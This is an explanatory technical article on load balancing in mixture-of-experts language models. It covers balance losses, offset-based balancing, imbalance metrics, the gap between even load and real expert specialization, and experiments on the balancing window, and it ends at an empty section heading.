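# Balanced expert load without real expert specialization in mixture-of-experts models

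## How expert layers work and why their load is balanced

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network, now usually a large language model, in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This lets the model store far more parameters than it uses for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them per token. Developers usually train such models so that every expert receives roughly the same number of tokens. Whether the experts have also learned to do different work is a separate question, though the word "expert" can lead people to assume they have.

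### From one feed-forward block to many

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents each token as a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and then a small network called a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. An expert layer replaces the feed-forward block with N blocks, called experts, which usually have the same shape but different weights. It also adds a router, a small learned function that scores the N experts for each token.

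For a token vector x, the router multiplies x by a learned matrix and gets one score $h_i$ per expert. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j}}$$

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest $p_i$ (top-k selection), runs only those, multiplies each output by its routing weight, and adds the results:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

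Suppose there are four experts, k is 2, and the probabilities for a token are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first two experts run, and the output is 0.5 times the first result plus 0.3 times the second. The other two experts use no compute and add nothing to the output.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built the first very large layers of this kind, with up to thousands of experts. The notation above follows Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), who used k = 1 in *Switch Transformers*; earlier transformers with expert layers had used k = 2. The model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) instead puts each score through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1 independently of the others, and then rescales the selected scores to add up to one. Many recent models also use fine-grained experts (many small ones, several active at once), and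 some add a shared expert that processes every token.

Language models learn by predicting the next token. The cross-entropy loss is the average, over tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to that loss, so a perplexity of 9.5 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 9.5 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

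### Collapse, and two reasons to prevent it

An expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. Shazeer and colleagues found that their router tended to give large weights to the same few experts every time. This imbalance reinforces itself, because favoured experts train faster and become better, so the router selects them even more. The result is collapse, in which a few experts receive nearly all tokens and the rest are barely trained.

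Routers tend to collapse, but they do not always do so. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) includes a toy case with two experts, each able to fit only a straight line, and a target that behaves differently on the left and right halves of an interval. If any external push towards one expert is small, the router learns a boundary near the middle and uses both. Once the push grows large enough, the router sends everything to that expert and the error rises. A router can therefore find a sensible division by itself when the task has one and neither expert starts with a large advantage. This is not guaranteed in large models, so developers take steps in advance to prevent collapse.

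Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give two reasons for balancing load. The first is effectiveness, because experts that get few updates are wasted parameters. The second is efficiency. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and a layer cannot pass on its results until the busiest expert has finished, so the processors that hold less-used experts sit idle and cost money. Overload had a harsher effect in the Switch Transformer, where each expert had a fixed capacity per batch and tokens beyond it skipped the layer's computation.

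These reasons call for somewhat different kinds of balance. Keeping hardware busy requires even load within each batch that the machines process together, while training an expert requires only that enough tokens reach it over the whole run. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, points out that engineers can also reduce idle hardware without changing the router, by copying busy experts or moving them between devices. Neither reason requires the experts to learn different things. An evenly loaded layer of near-duplicates would meet both requirements, although the model's quality might be disappointing.

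### The balance loss

The older remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. Shazeer and colleagues began by penalizing unequal "importance", the sum of an expert's routing weights over a batch. They noticed that this could be satisfied while load stayed lopsided, since one expert might receive a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. They therefore needed a second penalty for load. Fedus and colleagues merged the two into the form that most later work uses. For a batch of tokens, let

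- $f_i$ be the share of tokens that the router sends to expert i (its load), and
- $P_i$ be the mean, over all tokens in the batch, of the router probability $p_i$.

The balance loss is then

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus α times this, where α is a small coefficient. With k above one, implementations commonly divide the counts by k so that the $f_i$ still add up to one. If all N experts have a share of 1/N on both measures, the loss equals 1. If four experts have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on both, it is 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08.

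Developers want to even out $f_i$, but it is a count, and gradient descent cannot adjust a count directly. It can adjust $P_i$, which varies smoothly with the router's weights. In the product of the two, $f_i$ acts as a fixed multiplier that sets how hard training pushes $P_i$ down, so the busiest experts lose the most probability and, usually, some of their tokens.

Researchers disagree about how large the balancing penalty's coefficient should be. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced load quickly without disturbing the main loss. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried values from 0.01 down to zero and found that small coefficients let routing collapse, while large ones noticeably hurt the model. The coefficients in the two studies are not strictly comparable,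 because Wang and colleagues mainly used sigmoid scores, which need not add up to one. They concluded that the penalty sends its own gradients through the router, and that these conflict with the gradients for predicting text.

### Balancing without a loss

Wang and colleagues' alternative leaves the training loss alone and adjusts the selection step instead. Each expert i gets an offset $b_i$, which starts at zero. Then, for every training batch:

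1. The layer selects the k experts with the highest value of score plus offset, $s_i + b_i$.
2. It combines their outputs with routing weights that come from the scores $s_i$ alone. The offset plays no part here.
3. The model trains on the batch as usual, with the offsets held fixed.
4. A counter adds up how many tokens each expert received and compares the number with the average.
5. Every expert below the average has its offset raised by a small step u, and every expert above it has its offset lowered by u. Wang and colleagues found that u = 0.001 worked best.

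Step 2 means that an expert that receives a token only because of its offset still contributes in proportion to its score without the offset. The counts come from the previous batch, so a token's routing doesn't depend on later words in the text, which the model is supposed to predict.

### Measuring imbalance

Wang and colleagues also introduced what is now the usual yardstick, MaxVio, short for maximal violation:

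$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\text{maximum load} - \text{mean load}}{\text{mean load}}$$

If a layer has 8 experts and sends each of 8,000 tokens to k = 2 of them, it makes 16,000 assignments, an average of 2,000 per expert. If the busiest expert receives 3,000 tokens, MaxVio is (3,000 − 2,000)/2,000 = 0.5. MaxVio is 0 when the load is perfectly balanced and reaches its maximum, N/k − 1 = 3, when one expert receives every token.

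Offsets balanced the load much more evenly than the balance loss did, and they slightly improved perplexity. In a model with 1 billion parameters, MaxVio over a held-out set of text fell from 0.72 with the balance loss to 0.04 with offsets, and perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50. At 3 billion parameters, MaxVio fell from 0.52 to 0.04 and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92.

Other comparisons also weaken the link between even load and good prediction. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, trained 216 models of 1 billion parameters to tune four balancing schemes. Once tuned, the balance loss gave the most even load but the worst prediction, while a version of the offset method with shrinking steps gave the best prediction but the least even load. Much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues is probably due to the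 balance loss's coefficient, which Wang and colleagues fixed at 0.001 and Han and Zhong settled on 1 after their search. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ID Balancing*, compared methods on a much sparser layer, with 3 of 768 experts active. With the original offset rule, MaxVio reached 211 at the worst layer and step, out of a possible 255. Their own rule, which makes larger corrections for larger errors, kept the worst value to about 15, but both models finished with the same cross-entropy loss of 1.7426.

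MaxVio also measures only the busiest expert, so it can miss experts that get too few tokens. If one expert in a hundred receives nothing and the other ninety-nine share its tokens equally, MaxVio is about 0.01. Jin and colleagues therefore also report MinVio, which measures the shortfall of the least-used expert and reaches 1 when that expert gets no tokens. In their test of the original offset rule, overload had mostly subsided by the end of training, but MinVio stayed near 1 in several layers.

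### What current models use

Models use both remedies, often together. DeepSeek-V3 and V4 rely on offsets plus a very weak balance loss that guards against extreme imbalance within a single sequence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pairing with a stronger loss and an offset step that shrinks late in training. Kimi K3 uses Quantile Balancing, which computes each offset directly from the spread of scores in the batch instead of approaching it gradually (*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, by Li's account, and the model in the *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) keep the balance loss but count load over the global batch, meaning all the text in one training step. The choice may matter less than the number of papers suggests. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) ran over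 2,000 training runs and found that a wide range of balancing settings gave nearly the same quality, though a few combinations did harm.

### Two senses of specialization

Experts can be "specialized" in two senses. Routing specialization means that different kinds of input go to different experts, and recording where tokens go is enough to establish it. Functional specialization means that the experts compute different things, so removing one or swapping it for another harms the model in specific ways. Establishing it requires making such changes and measuring what gets worse.

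Different weights don't show that two experts have specialized, or even that they compute different functions. Experts normally start with different random weights, so the difference exists before training begins. Shuffling the hidden units of a feed-forward network, along with their connections, also rearranges its weight matrices without changing its output for any input, so two experts whose weights look unrelated can compute the same function.

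Routing can also be specialized before the experts have learned anything. DeepSeek-V4's first few expert layers use hash routing, in which a fixed formula assigns experts according to the token's identity, so these layers sort their input perfectly by token from the first step of training.

*Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) reports 144 experts that count as exclusive to vision in Kimi-VL, a model that handles images as well as text and balances its experts with offsets. Setting the offsets to zero reduces that number to 53 and changes the model's score on each test by at most 5 points, which is within the noise for 120 questions. Most of the apparent vision experts were therefore a by-product of load balancing, though a routing map would have made them look specialized.

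Developers optimize load as a measurable proxy for what they want, which is a set of experts that each contribute something useful, but an even load doesn't show what the experts have learned. Load can be almost perfectly balanced when a router assigns tokens to experts in rotation, so that every expert sees the same mixture of text. It can be just as balanced when the router sends chemistry to one expert and French to another, if the training text contains equal amounts of each. *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (2026) comes close to showing this in practice. Its method pushes different categories of data towards different experts during training, and the balance loss barely changes, although a strong balance loss suppresses the method's benefit.

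## What the mathematics of the balance loss does and does not require

The balance loss depends only on each expert's load and mean probability, so routings that differ in other ways can have the same loss. For example, a layer with four experts and top-1 routing, which sends each token to one expert, might receive a batch of eight tokens, four from code and four from prose. The table shows how many tokens each expert receives under two possible routings.

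| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted routing: code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorted routing: prose | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed routing: code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed routing: prose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Sorted and mixed routing get the same loss

Suppose the router is confident, meaning that on every token it gives the chosen expert a probability close to 1. Each expert's mean probability $P_i$ then roughly equals its load $f_i$, and both are 1/4 for every expert under either routing. The loss is 4 × (4 × 1/4 × 1/4) = 1 in both cases. If the router instead sent all eight tokens to expert 1, then $f_1$ and $P_1$ would both be 1 and the loss would be 4, the highest possible with four experts. The loss therefore penalizes this collapse but doesn't favor either of the two balanced routings.

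Mutual information does. It measures how much knowing a token's domain (code or prose) reduces the uncertainty about which expert receives it:

$$I(\text{expert};\text{domain}) = H(\text{expert}) - H(\text{expert} \mid \text{domain})$$

H is entropy, here the uncertainty in bits about the expert. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) gives the recipe for computing it from a table like the one above: divide each count by the total to get joint probabilities, then add up rows and columns for the rest. With four equally busy experts, H(expert) is 2 bits. Under sorted routing, learning that a token is code still leaves two equally likely experts, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. That is the most that two equally common domains allow. Under mixed routing, learning the domain rules out nothing, and the mutual information is 0. (In a real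 sample this small, random routing would usually give a little more than 0 by chance.)

Collapse also gives 0, since there is no uncertainty about which expert will be chosen. Even load therefore has the advantage of leaving the most room for experts to divide up the input, though the router may not use that room.

Neither the balance loss nor the mutual information measures what the experts compute. Copying expert 1's weights over the other three would leave the balance loss at 1 under both routings, because the weights of a layer's experts don't appear in that layer's loss. The mutual information under sorted routing would also stay at 1 bit, even though it would no longer matter which expert processed a token. Bias-based balancing has the same limitation because it responds only to token counts, which are equal in the two routings.

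Training also minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which will favour sorting code from prose if that improves prediction. The balance loss favours neither sorting nor mixing them. One concern with mixed routing is that groups of experts trained on comparable mixtures of tokens may converge on redundant functions even when their load is balanced, as Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*. Their remedy includes a term that rewards the router for concentrating each token's probability on few experts. Like the balance loss, that term would have the same value for both routings in the eight-token example, because the router concentrates probability equally in both.

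This assumes a batch with both kinds of text. In a batch of only code, sorted routing would score 2 and the loss would penalize it, which is why Qiu and colleagues studied the balancing window.

### The gradient is zero when the counts are even

The value of the balance loss shows only which states are penalized equally. The loss's effect during training depends on its gradient, which determines how strongly and in which direction the loss changes the router's scores.

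Let $h_{t,j}$ be the router's score for expert j on token t before the softmax, $p_{t,j}$ the probability after it, and T the number of tokens in the batch. Raising one score raises that expert's probability and lowers the others, and the softmax has a simple derivative:

$$\frac{\partial p_{t,i}}{\partial h_{t,j}} = p_{t,i}\,(\delta_{ij} - p_{t,j})$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if i and j are the same expert and 0 otherwise. Training treats the counts $f_i$ as constants, so differentiating the balance loss gives

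$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial h_{t,j}} = \frac{N}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_{t,i}\,(\delta_{ij} - p_{t,j}) = \frac{N}{T}\, p_{t,j}\left(f_j - \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_{t,i}\right)$$

The sum in the last bracket is an average of the experts' loads, weighted by this token's probabilities. Training lowers expert j's score on the token if the expert's load is above that average and raises it if the load is below.

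When the counts are even, every $f_i$ is 1/N, so the weighted average is also 1/N and the bracket is zero. This holds for every token and every expert, however sharp or flat the probabilities are and whatever the tokens are about. At that point the balance loss neither encourages nor discourages specialization. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) derive the same gradient and describe balanced routing as a flat plateau, where the loss stays at exactly 1 as long as no token changes experts.

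Real batches are rarely exactly even, so the balance loss still puts some pressure on the router. This pressure is weakest for tokens the router is most confident about, so the loss mostly changes the routing of undecided tokens. Suppose four experts have loads of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Leaving out the shared factor 1/T, a token with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has a gradient of 4 × 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.28) = 0.19 on the score of the overloaded expert. For a token that gives the same expert a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the gradient is 0.02, about an eighth as much.

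The same gradient also flows back through the token vectors that enter the router and into earlier layers, including their experts. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) questions whether a feed-forward block in layer 1 should be responsible for balancing the load in layer 10, and gives this as one reason to use offsets instead. The balance loss can therefore change what experts compute, but only indirectly, and it has no term that favors differences between them.

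### Uniform averages do not require uniform tokens

A common complaint is that the balance loss forces the router to give every token nearly equal probabilities for all experts, which would make specialization impossible. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), whose method *LoRA-Mixer* routes tokens among small add-on modules, write that the loss tends to reduce the variation in routing between tokens and so drives it towards uniformity. In their appendix, they support this by replacing the loss with a smooth stand-in, the sum of the squared average probabilities, and showing that it is smallest when every expert's average is 1/N.

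The algebra is correct, but it applies to averages over tokens, so the conclusion about individual tokens doesn't follow. Under sorted routing, the router gives one expert a probability of nearly 1 for each token and the others nearly 0, yet each expert's average is still 1/4. The stand-in is therefore at its minimum even though the routing of each token is about as far from uniform as it can be.

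*Input Domain Aware MoE* (Hua, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim and adds that the loss causes tokens to pile up near the boundaries between experts. The added claim is more plausible, because the loss stops pushing on a token once the counts are even. A token that has just crossed from a busy expert to a quieter one may therefore stay close to the boundary, where a small change in its vector could send it back. The paper's evidence includes two heat maps of routing probabilities on the same text, one from a conventional router and one from the paper's own router, whose probabilities are much less flat. But the paper's router uses a different scoring rule and trains separately from the prediction task, so the maps can't isolate the effect of the balance loss. Flat probabilities may well be common in models trained with the balance loss, but the mathematics doesn't require them.

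### A low loss with uneven counts

The loss can also be low when the routing is not balanced at all. Suppose the router gives all eight tokens probabilities of 0.253 for expert 1 and 0.249 for each of the others. Every token goes to expert 1, so $f_1$ is 1 and the layer has collapsed. But $P_1$ is only 0.253, so the loss is 4 × 1 × 0.253 = 1.012, close to the balanced value of 1.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

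$$L_{\text{balance}} = 1 + N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)\left(P_i - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

The loss measures whether the experts with above-average counts also have above-average probabilities. If they do, the loss is above 1. If either the counts or the average probabilities are uniform, it is exactly 1, however uneven the other is.

The gradient still pushes strongly away from this near-tie. By the formula above, again without the 1/T, the gradient on expert 1's score is 4 × 0.253 × (1 − 0.253) = 0.76 for every token, so training lowers that score. In a confident collapse, where expert 1 has a probability of 0.97 on every token, the loss is 3.88 but the gradient is only 0.12. A loss near 1 can therefore hide a collapse that is easy to correct, and a collapse with a much higher loss can be slow to correct.

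The loss can even fall below 1. Suppose the router gives the four experts probabilities of 0.34, 0, 0.33 and 0.33 for every code token, and 0, 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for every prose token. (A softmax can't produce an exact zero, but it can come very close.) All code then goes to expert 1 and all prose to expert 2, and experts 3 and 4 never receive a token. The loads are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, while the mean probabilities are 0.17, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.33, so the loss is 4 × (0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.17) = 0.68. The loss is therefore lower for this layer, with its two dead experts, than for a perfectly balanced one. The mutual information between domain and expert is 1 bit, the same as under sorted routing, so it doesn't reveal the dead experts either.

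Tao and colleagues call this pattern token gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts so that one party wins many seats narrowly while its opponents' votes are wasted. They show that with two experts, the loss can approach 7/8 when one expert receives three times as many tokens as the other. The loss can go even lower with more experts, approaching 0.08 with 64 experts of which 48 never receive a token.

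Several papers get this wrong. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) repeats the usual statement that uniform routing minimizes the loss. *MoETTA* (2025), a method for adapting image classifiers to unfamiliar data, includes a proof that the loss under top-1 routing is never below 1, and equals 1 only if every token has uniform probabilities. Sorted routing contradicts the second claim, since its loss is 1 with very sharp probabilities. The proof wrongly equates the sum of $f_i P_i$ with the average probability of the winning expert. Under sorted routing, that average is about 1, while the sum is 1/4. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* correctly notes in passing that balanced routing is not the global minimum.

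These examples are constructed, and training won't necessarily reach a low-loss state just because one exists. In the example with two dead experts, the gradient also favours the unused experts, which trail by only 0.01. Such a state can last only if something else keeps the experts in use slightly ahead. The cross-entropy loss could do that if those experts are already better at predicting the text.

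Tao and colleagues report one training run that appears to show this, in a model with 64 experts per layer and four active per token. With a coefficient α of 0.05, the balance loss, averaged over 47 expert layers, fell from 1.00 to 0.88, while the busiest expert's load in the worst layer rose from 2.7 to 6.3 times the mean and cross-entropy rose from 2.47 to 2.52. A second run, restarted from the same checkpoint with α at 0.005, kept improving with no rise in imbalance. The logs lack the probabilities needed to confirm that narrow wins were the cause, and this is a single configuration. Still, the result is enough to rule out using the balance loss as a measure of balance, and counting tokens is easy and more reliable.

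One response is to change the loss. In *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object that the standard loss doesn't minimize any well-defined quantity over the training data as a whole. They replace it with a strictly convex function of the average probabilities, which has a single minimum where all the averages are equal, so no routing can score lower than balanced routing. But sorted and mixed routing both have equal averages, so both reach the minimum, and the near-tie collapse nearly does. Because the method ignores the counts, its gradient almost vanishes in that collapse, whereas the standard loss would have a large gradient there. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) deals with this by adding a second loss for the assignments, as Shazeer and colleagues did. The problem may be minor in practice. Chen and colleagues measured more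 even loads with their method than with the standard loss, so their router evidently didn't settle into a near-tie.

### Pairs of experts that always work together

When each token uses more than one expert, perfectly balanced experts can still be wasted in another way, because two of them can receive exactly the same tokens. *Expert Race* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image-generating models, gives a toy example with four experts and two active per token. Experts 1 and 2 receive the same tokens, and so do experts 3 and 4. Every expert processes two tokens, so the load is even.

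Because the layer sums its experts' outputs, two experts that always run together are equivalent to one expert with the hidden units of both, except that the routing weights can scale the two halves differently. Choosing two of four experts allows six combinations per token, but when the experts always run in the same two pairs, the layer is only choosing between two wide experts.

In a top-2 version of the eight-token example, every code token selects experts 1 and 2, and every prose token selects experts 3 and 4, with a probability of 0.5 for each selected expert. Each expert receives 4 of the 16 assignments and has a mean probability of 0.25. The loss is 1, and the mutual information between domain and expert is 1 bit, the same as under sorted top-1 routing. Both measures treat experts one at a time, so neither captures the problem that experts 1 and 2 are always selected together, as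 are experts 3 and 4.

The layer has lost the ability to combine experts 1 and 2 differently for different tokens, which is a large part of the reason for having many small experts. The two experts are not necessarily interchangeable, since they may compute quite different things, and removing either could do harm.

The toy example is an extreme case. In Yuan and colleagues' measurements, ordinary balancing spread selections across considerably more pairs of experts, even though nothing in the balance loss formula requires this. They trained a model with 32 experts, four active at a time, and estimated the share of possible expert pairs that account for 95% of joint selections. The share was 19% without balancing, 72% with the balance loss, and 83% with their proposed remedy, a loss on pairs. But image quality was slightly worse with the balance loss than without balancing, with a Fréchet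 inception distance (a standard error measure for generated images, lower being better) of 11.67 against 11.38.

### Why mutual information is not enough either

Mutual information separates sorted from mixed routing, but its usefulness as a measure of specialization depends heavily on which variable is paired with the choice of expert. The calculation above used the domain. Many papers use the token itself, which needs no labels and captures divisions of work unrelated to subject. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses a normalized version to compare two kinds of router and finds almost no difference.

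However, a fixed rule can maximize this measure without any learning. Suppose the eight tokens are different entries in the model's vocabulary, with code tokens numbered 1 to 4 and prose tokens 5 to 8. A simple hash divides each number by four and uses the remainder to pick the expert, so tokens 1 and 5 go to one expert, 2 and 6 to another, and so on. Each expert gets one code token and one prose token, which is the mixed routing from the table.

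The token now determines the expert, so H(expert | token) is 0 and the mutual information between token and expert equals H(expert), which is 2 bits, the maximum for four experts. The mutual information between domain and expert is still 0. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialization, uses the same decomposition and associates a conditional entropy near zero with specialized experts. But any deterministic routing rule makes the conditional entropy zero, and even load then maximizes H(expert). If its load is even, a hash like the one in DeepSeek-V4's first expert layers reaches the maximum mutual information before training starts, and would do so if all the experts were identical.

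Learned routers can also end up close to a hash. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes a model whose router sends a given vocabulary entry to the same expert regardless of context. The router does group related words, sending "has" and "had" to one expert and "will" and "would" to another. These preferences formed very early in training and hardly changed afterwards, even when the share of code in the training data fell from about 52% to 20%.

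Experts behind a hash can still come to differ. Each one trains only on its own tokens and may well become better at them than the other experts. *OpenMoE* infers something similar from the fixed routing, reasoning that moving a token to an expert that has never seen it would raise the loss a lot, so training moves the token back. If that is right, the experts have specialized functionally, but the mutual information would have been just as high at the start of training as at the end.

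## Training experiments that vary the balancing window

The balance loss is the same for sorted and mixed routing only when the balancing window, the set of tokens over which training counts load, contains both code and prose. Suppose the window holds only code, and a confident router keeps code on experts 1 and 2 of four. Those two experts each have a load and a mean probability of 1/2, and the other two have 0, so the loss is 4 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2. A router that spreads code evenly over all four experts has a loss of only 1, so the balance loss now penalizes specialization.

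It doesn't help if a second window, on another device, holds only prose. Sorted routing scores 2 there as well, so the average of the two losses is 2. Pooling the counts from both windows before computing the loss gives 1. If the router is confident, so that $P_i$ roughly equals $f_i$, and all W windows are the same size, the difference has a simple form:

$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(f_i^{(w)}\right)^2 = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i^{\,2} + N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}_w\!\left(f_i^{(w)}\right)$$

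The left side is the average loss over separate windows. The first term on the right is the loss over the pooled tokens, and the second grows with the variance of each expert's load from window to window. In the example, every expert has a load of 1/2 in one window and 0 in the other, a variance of 1/16, so the extra term is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If an expert prefers one subject, its load varies between single-subject windows, and averaging the loss over narrow windows penalizes that variation. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that averaging a nonlinear balance penalty over small batches pushes the router to balance each batch separately.

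An undecided code token in the code-only window might have a probability of 0.4 for each of the two code experts and 0.1 for each of the two prose experts. The formula in the previous section, again without the factor 1/T, then gives a gradient of 0.16 on the score of each code expert and −0.16 on the score of each prose expert. Training therefore pushes the token towards the prose experts, even if they are worse at predicting code. With pooled counts, every load is 1/4 and the gradient is zero.

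### Where narrow windows come from

Narrow windows result largely from how training software divides its work. One training step uses a global batch of hundreds or thousands of sequences, which the software splits into micro-batches of a few sequences per device. According to Qiu and colleagues, most open-source frameworks compute the balance loss within each micro-batch, then average the results. Developers also tend to fill a micro-batch with text from one domain, which makes the overall data mixture easier to control, so real micro-batches can look a lot like the code-only window. Tao and colleagues therefore treat the window as part of the training objective.

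The remedy is to share counts between devices:

1. Each device counts how many of its tokens went to each expert.
2. The devices combine these counts into a common load $\bar f_i$ for each expert.
3. Each device multiplies the common loads by its own mean probabilities, and training averages the resulting losses.

With the loads held fixed, the loss is linear in the probabilities, so this average equals the loss over the tokens from all devices. The devices exchange only one number per expert in each layer, which is far less data than the routing of every token.

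When developers have too few devices to process a global batch at once, each device works through several micro-batches before the model's weights change. For this case, Qiu and colleagues add a buffer that accumulates each expert's token count across micro-batches and resets after each weight update. The buffer only approximates balancing over the global batch, because the first micro-batch in each step still has a narrower window than the last.

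### Wider windows improve prediction

Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with 3.4 billion, 15 billion and 43 billion parameters, of which 0.6, 2.54 and 6.6 billion are active per token. The smallest has 64 routed experts per layer and the other two have 160. All three use four routed experts per token plus four shared experts, and none drops tokens when an expert is overloaded. Training used 120 or 400 billion tokens of multilingual, mathematical and general text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The table gives average perplexity on held-out text from eight domains, with the balancing window, measured in sequences, in brackets.

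| Model | Training tokens | Balancing method | Narrow window | Wide window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Balance loss | 8.167 (4) | 8.038 (512) |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Offsets | 8.521 (4) | 8.080 (512) |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | Balance loss | 7.347 (4) | 7.198 (512) |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | Balance loss | 5.778 (16) | 5.603 (512) |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | Balance loss | 5.862 (8) | 5.779 (128, with buffer) |

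Widening the window lowered perplexity in every comparison. Most of the improvement came from the first increases in window size. In the first row, a window of 32 sequences brought perplexity to 8.062, achieving about four fifths of the total improvement. In the longer runs of the small model, gains slowed beyond 128 sequences. Benchmark scores mostly rose too, but less consistently. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the 15-billion-parameter model improved from 48.07 to 54.28, but the small model trained on 400 billion tokens scored higher with a window of 128 (28.81) than with 512 (25.40).

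Balancing with offsets depended on the window even more. Its perplexity was 0.354 higher than that of the balance loss with a window of four sequences, and 0.042 higher with 512. The models with offsets used sigmoid scores and the others softmax, so these gaps may not be due to the balancing method alone. That difference doesn't affect comparisons within each method, and both methods improved a good deal with the larger window. Small windows probably hurt offsets more because an offset applies to every token alike. Counts from four sequences adjust it to the topics of those sequences, and the next ones may be about something else.

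In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, a study of models that handle images and text, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) give a common explanation for why recent models have specialized experts. They credit global-batch balance losses, as in Qwen3, and offsets, as in DeepSeek-V3, and say that offsets give experts the most freedom to specialize. They cite Qiu and colleagues for both. But in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the model that used offsets with a narrow window had the worst perplexity of all the small models trained on 120 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 counts load over the whole batch, so its wide window may explain much of the specialization that Xu and colleagues attribute to the offsets.

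### Diversity or sheer numbers?

A window of 512 sequences contains more varied text than a window of four, but it also contains 128 times as many tokens. The larger sample gives a less noisy estimate of each expert's load, and that alone might improve training. Qiu and colleagues used a shuffle control to separate the effect of varied text from the effect of sample size. They gathered the routing choices from all devices, drew a random sample of tokens the size of one micro-batch, and computed the loads from that sample. The sample had as few tokens as the narrow window but the same mixture of text as the wide one.

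With a micro-batch of four sequences, perplexity was 8.167 for the narrow window, 8.041 for the shuffled sample and 8.038 for the wide window. In longer runs with a micro-batch of two, the figures were 7.383, 7.214 and 7.198. The shuffled sample achieved about 98% of the wide window's improvement over the narrow one in the first case and 91% in the second, so diversity explains nearly all of the improvement and the number of tokens explains at most a small remainder.

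That is plausible because four sequences contain 16,384 tokens, and with four of 64 experts active, each expert receives about 1,024 of them on average. Counts that large already estimate load fairly well for the kind of text in those sequences, but four sequences don't represent the full mix of training text.

Reducing the penalty's coefficient did not lower perplexity as much as widening the window, which suggests that the narrow window's problem is not simply that it makes the penalty too strong. With the narrow window, reducing the coefficient from 0.008 to 0.004 moved perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, and reducing it further to 0.001 gave 8.159, still far from the wider window's 8.038. A weaker penalty over a narrow window still pushes each sequence towards even load, and it does less to prevent real imbalance.

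Qiu and colleagues also changed the window partway through training, in runs of 100,000 steps:

| Window (sequences) | Step of the change | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | none | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 | 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 | 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 | 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | none | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 | 50,000 | 7.373 |

Even changing the window a tenth of the way through the run recovered only a little over half of the possible gain. This fits the finding in *OpenMoE* that routing preferences form early and then hardly change. More surprisingly, 50,000 steps with a wide window left almost no advantage once the window narrowed (last row). Routing is apparently hard to improve late in training, but a new constraint can still disrupt it.

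Wide windows slow training. In the largest model, a training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55, and only about one percentage point of the slowdown came from sharing counts. Most of the rest came from local imbalance, since a device processing a batch of code uses some experts much more than others. Adding a micro-batch balance loss at 1% of the main coefficient cut the step time to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

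### Expert use by subject

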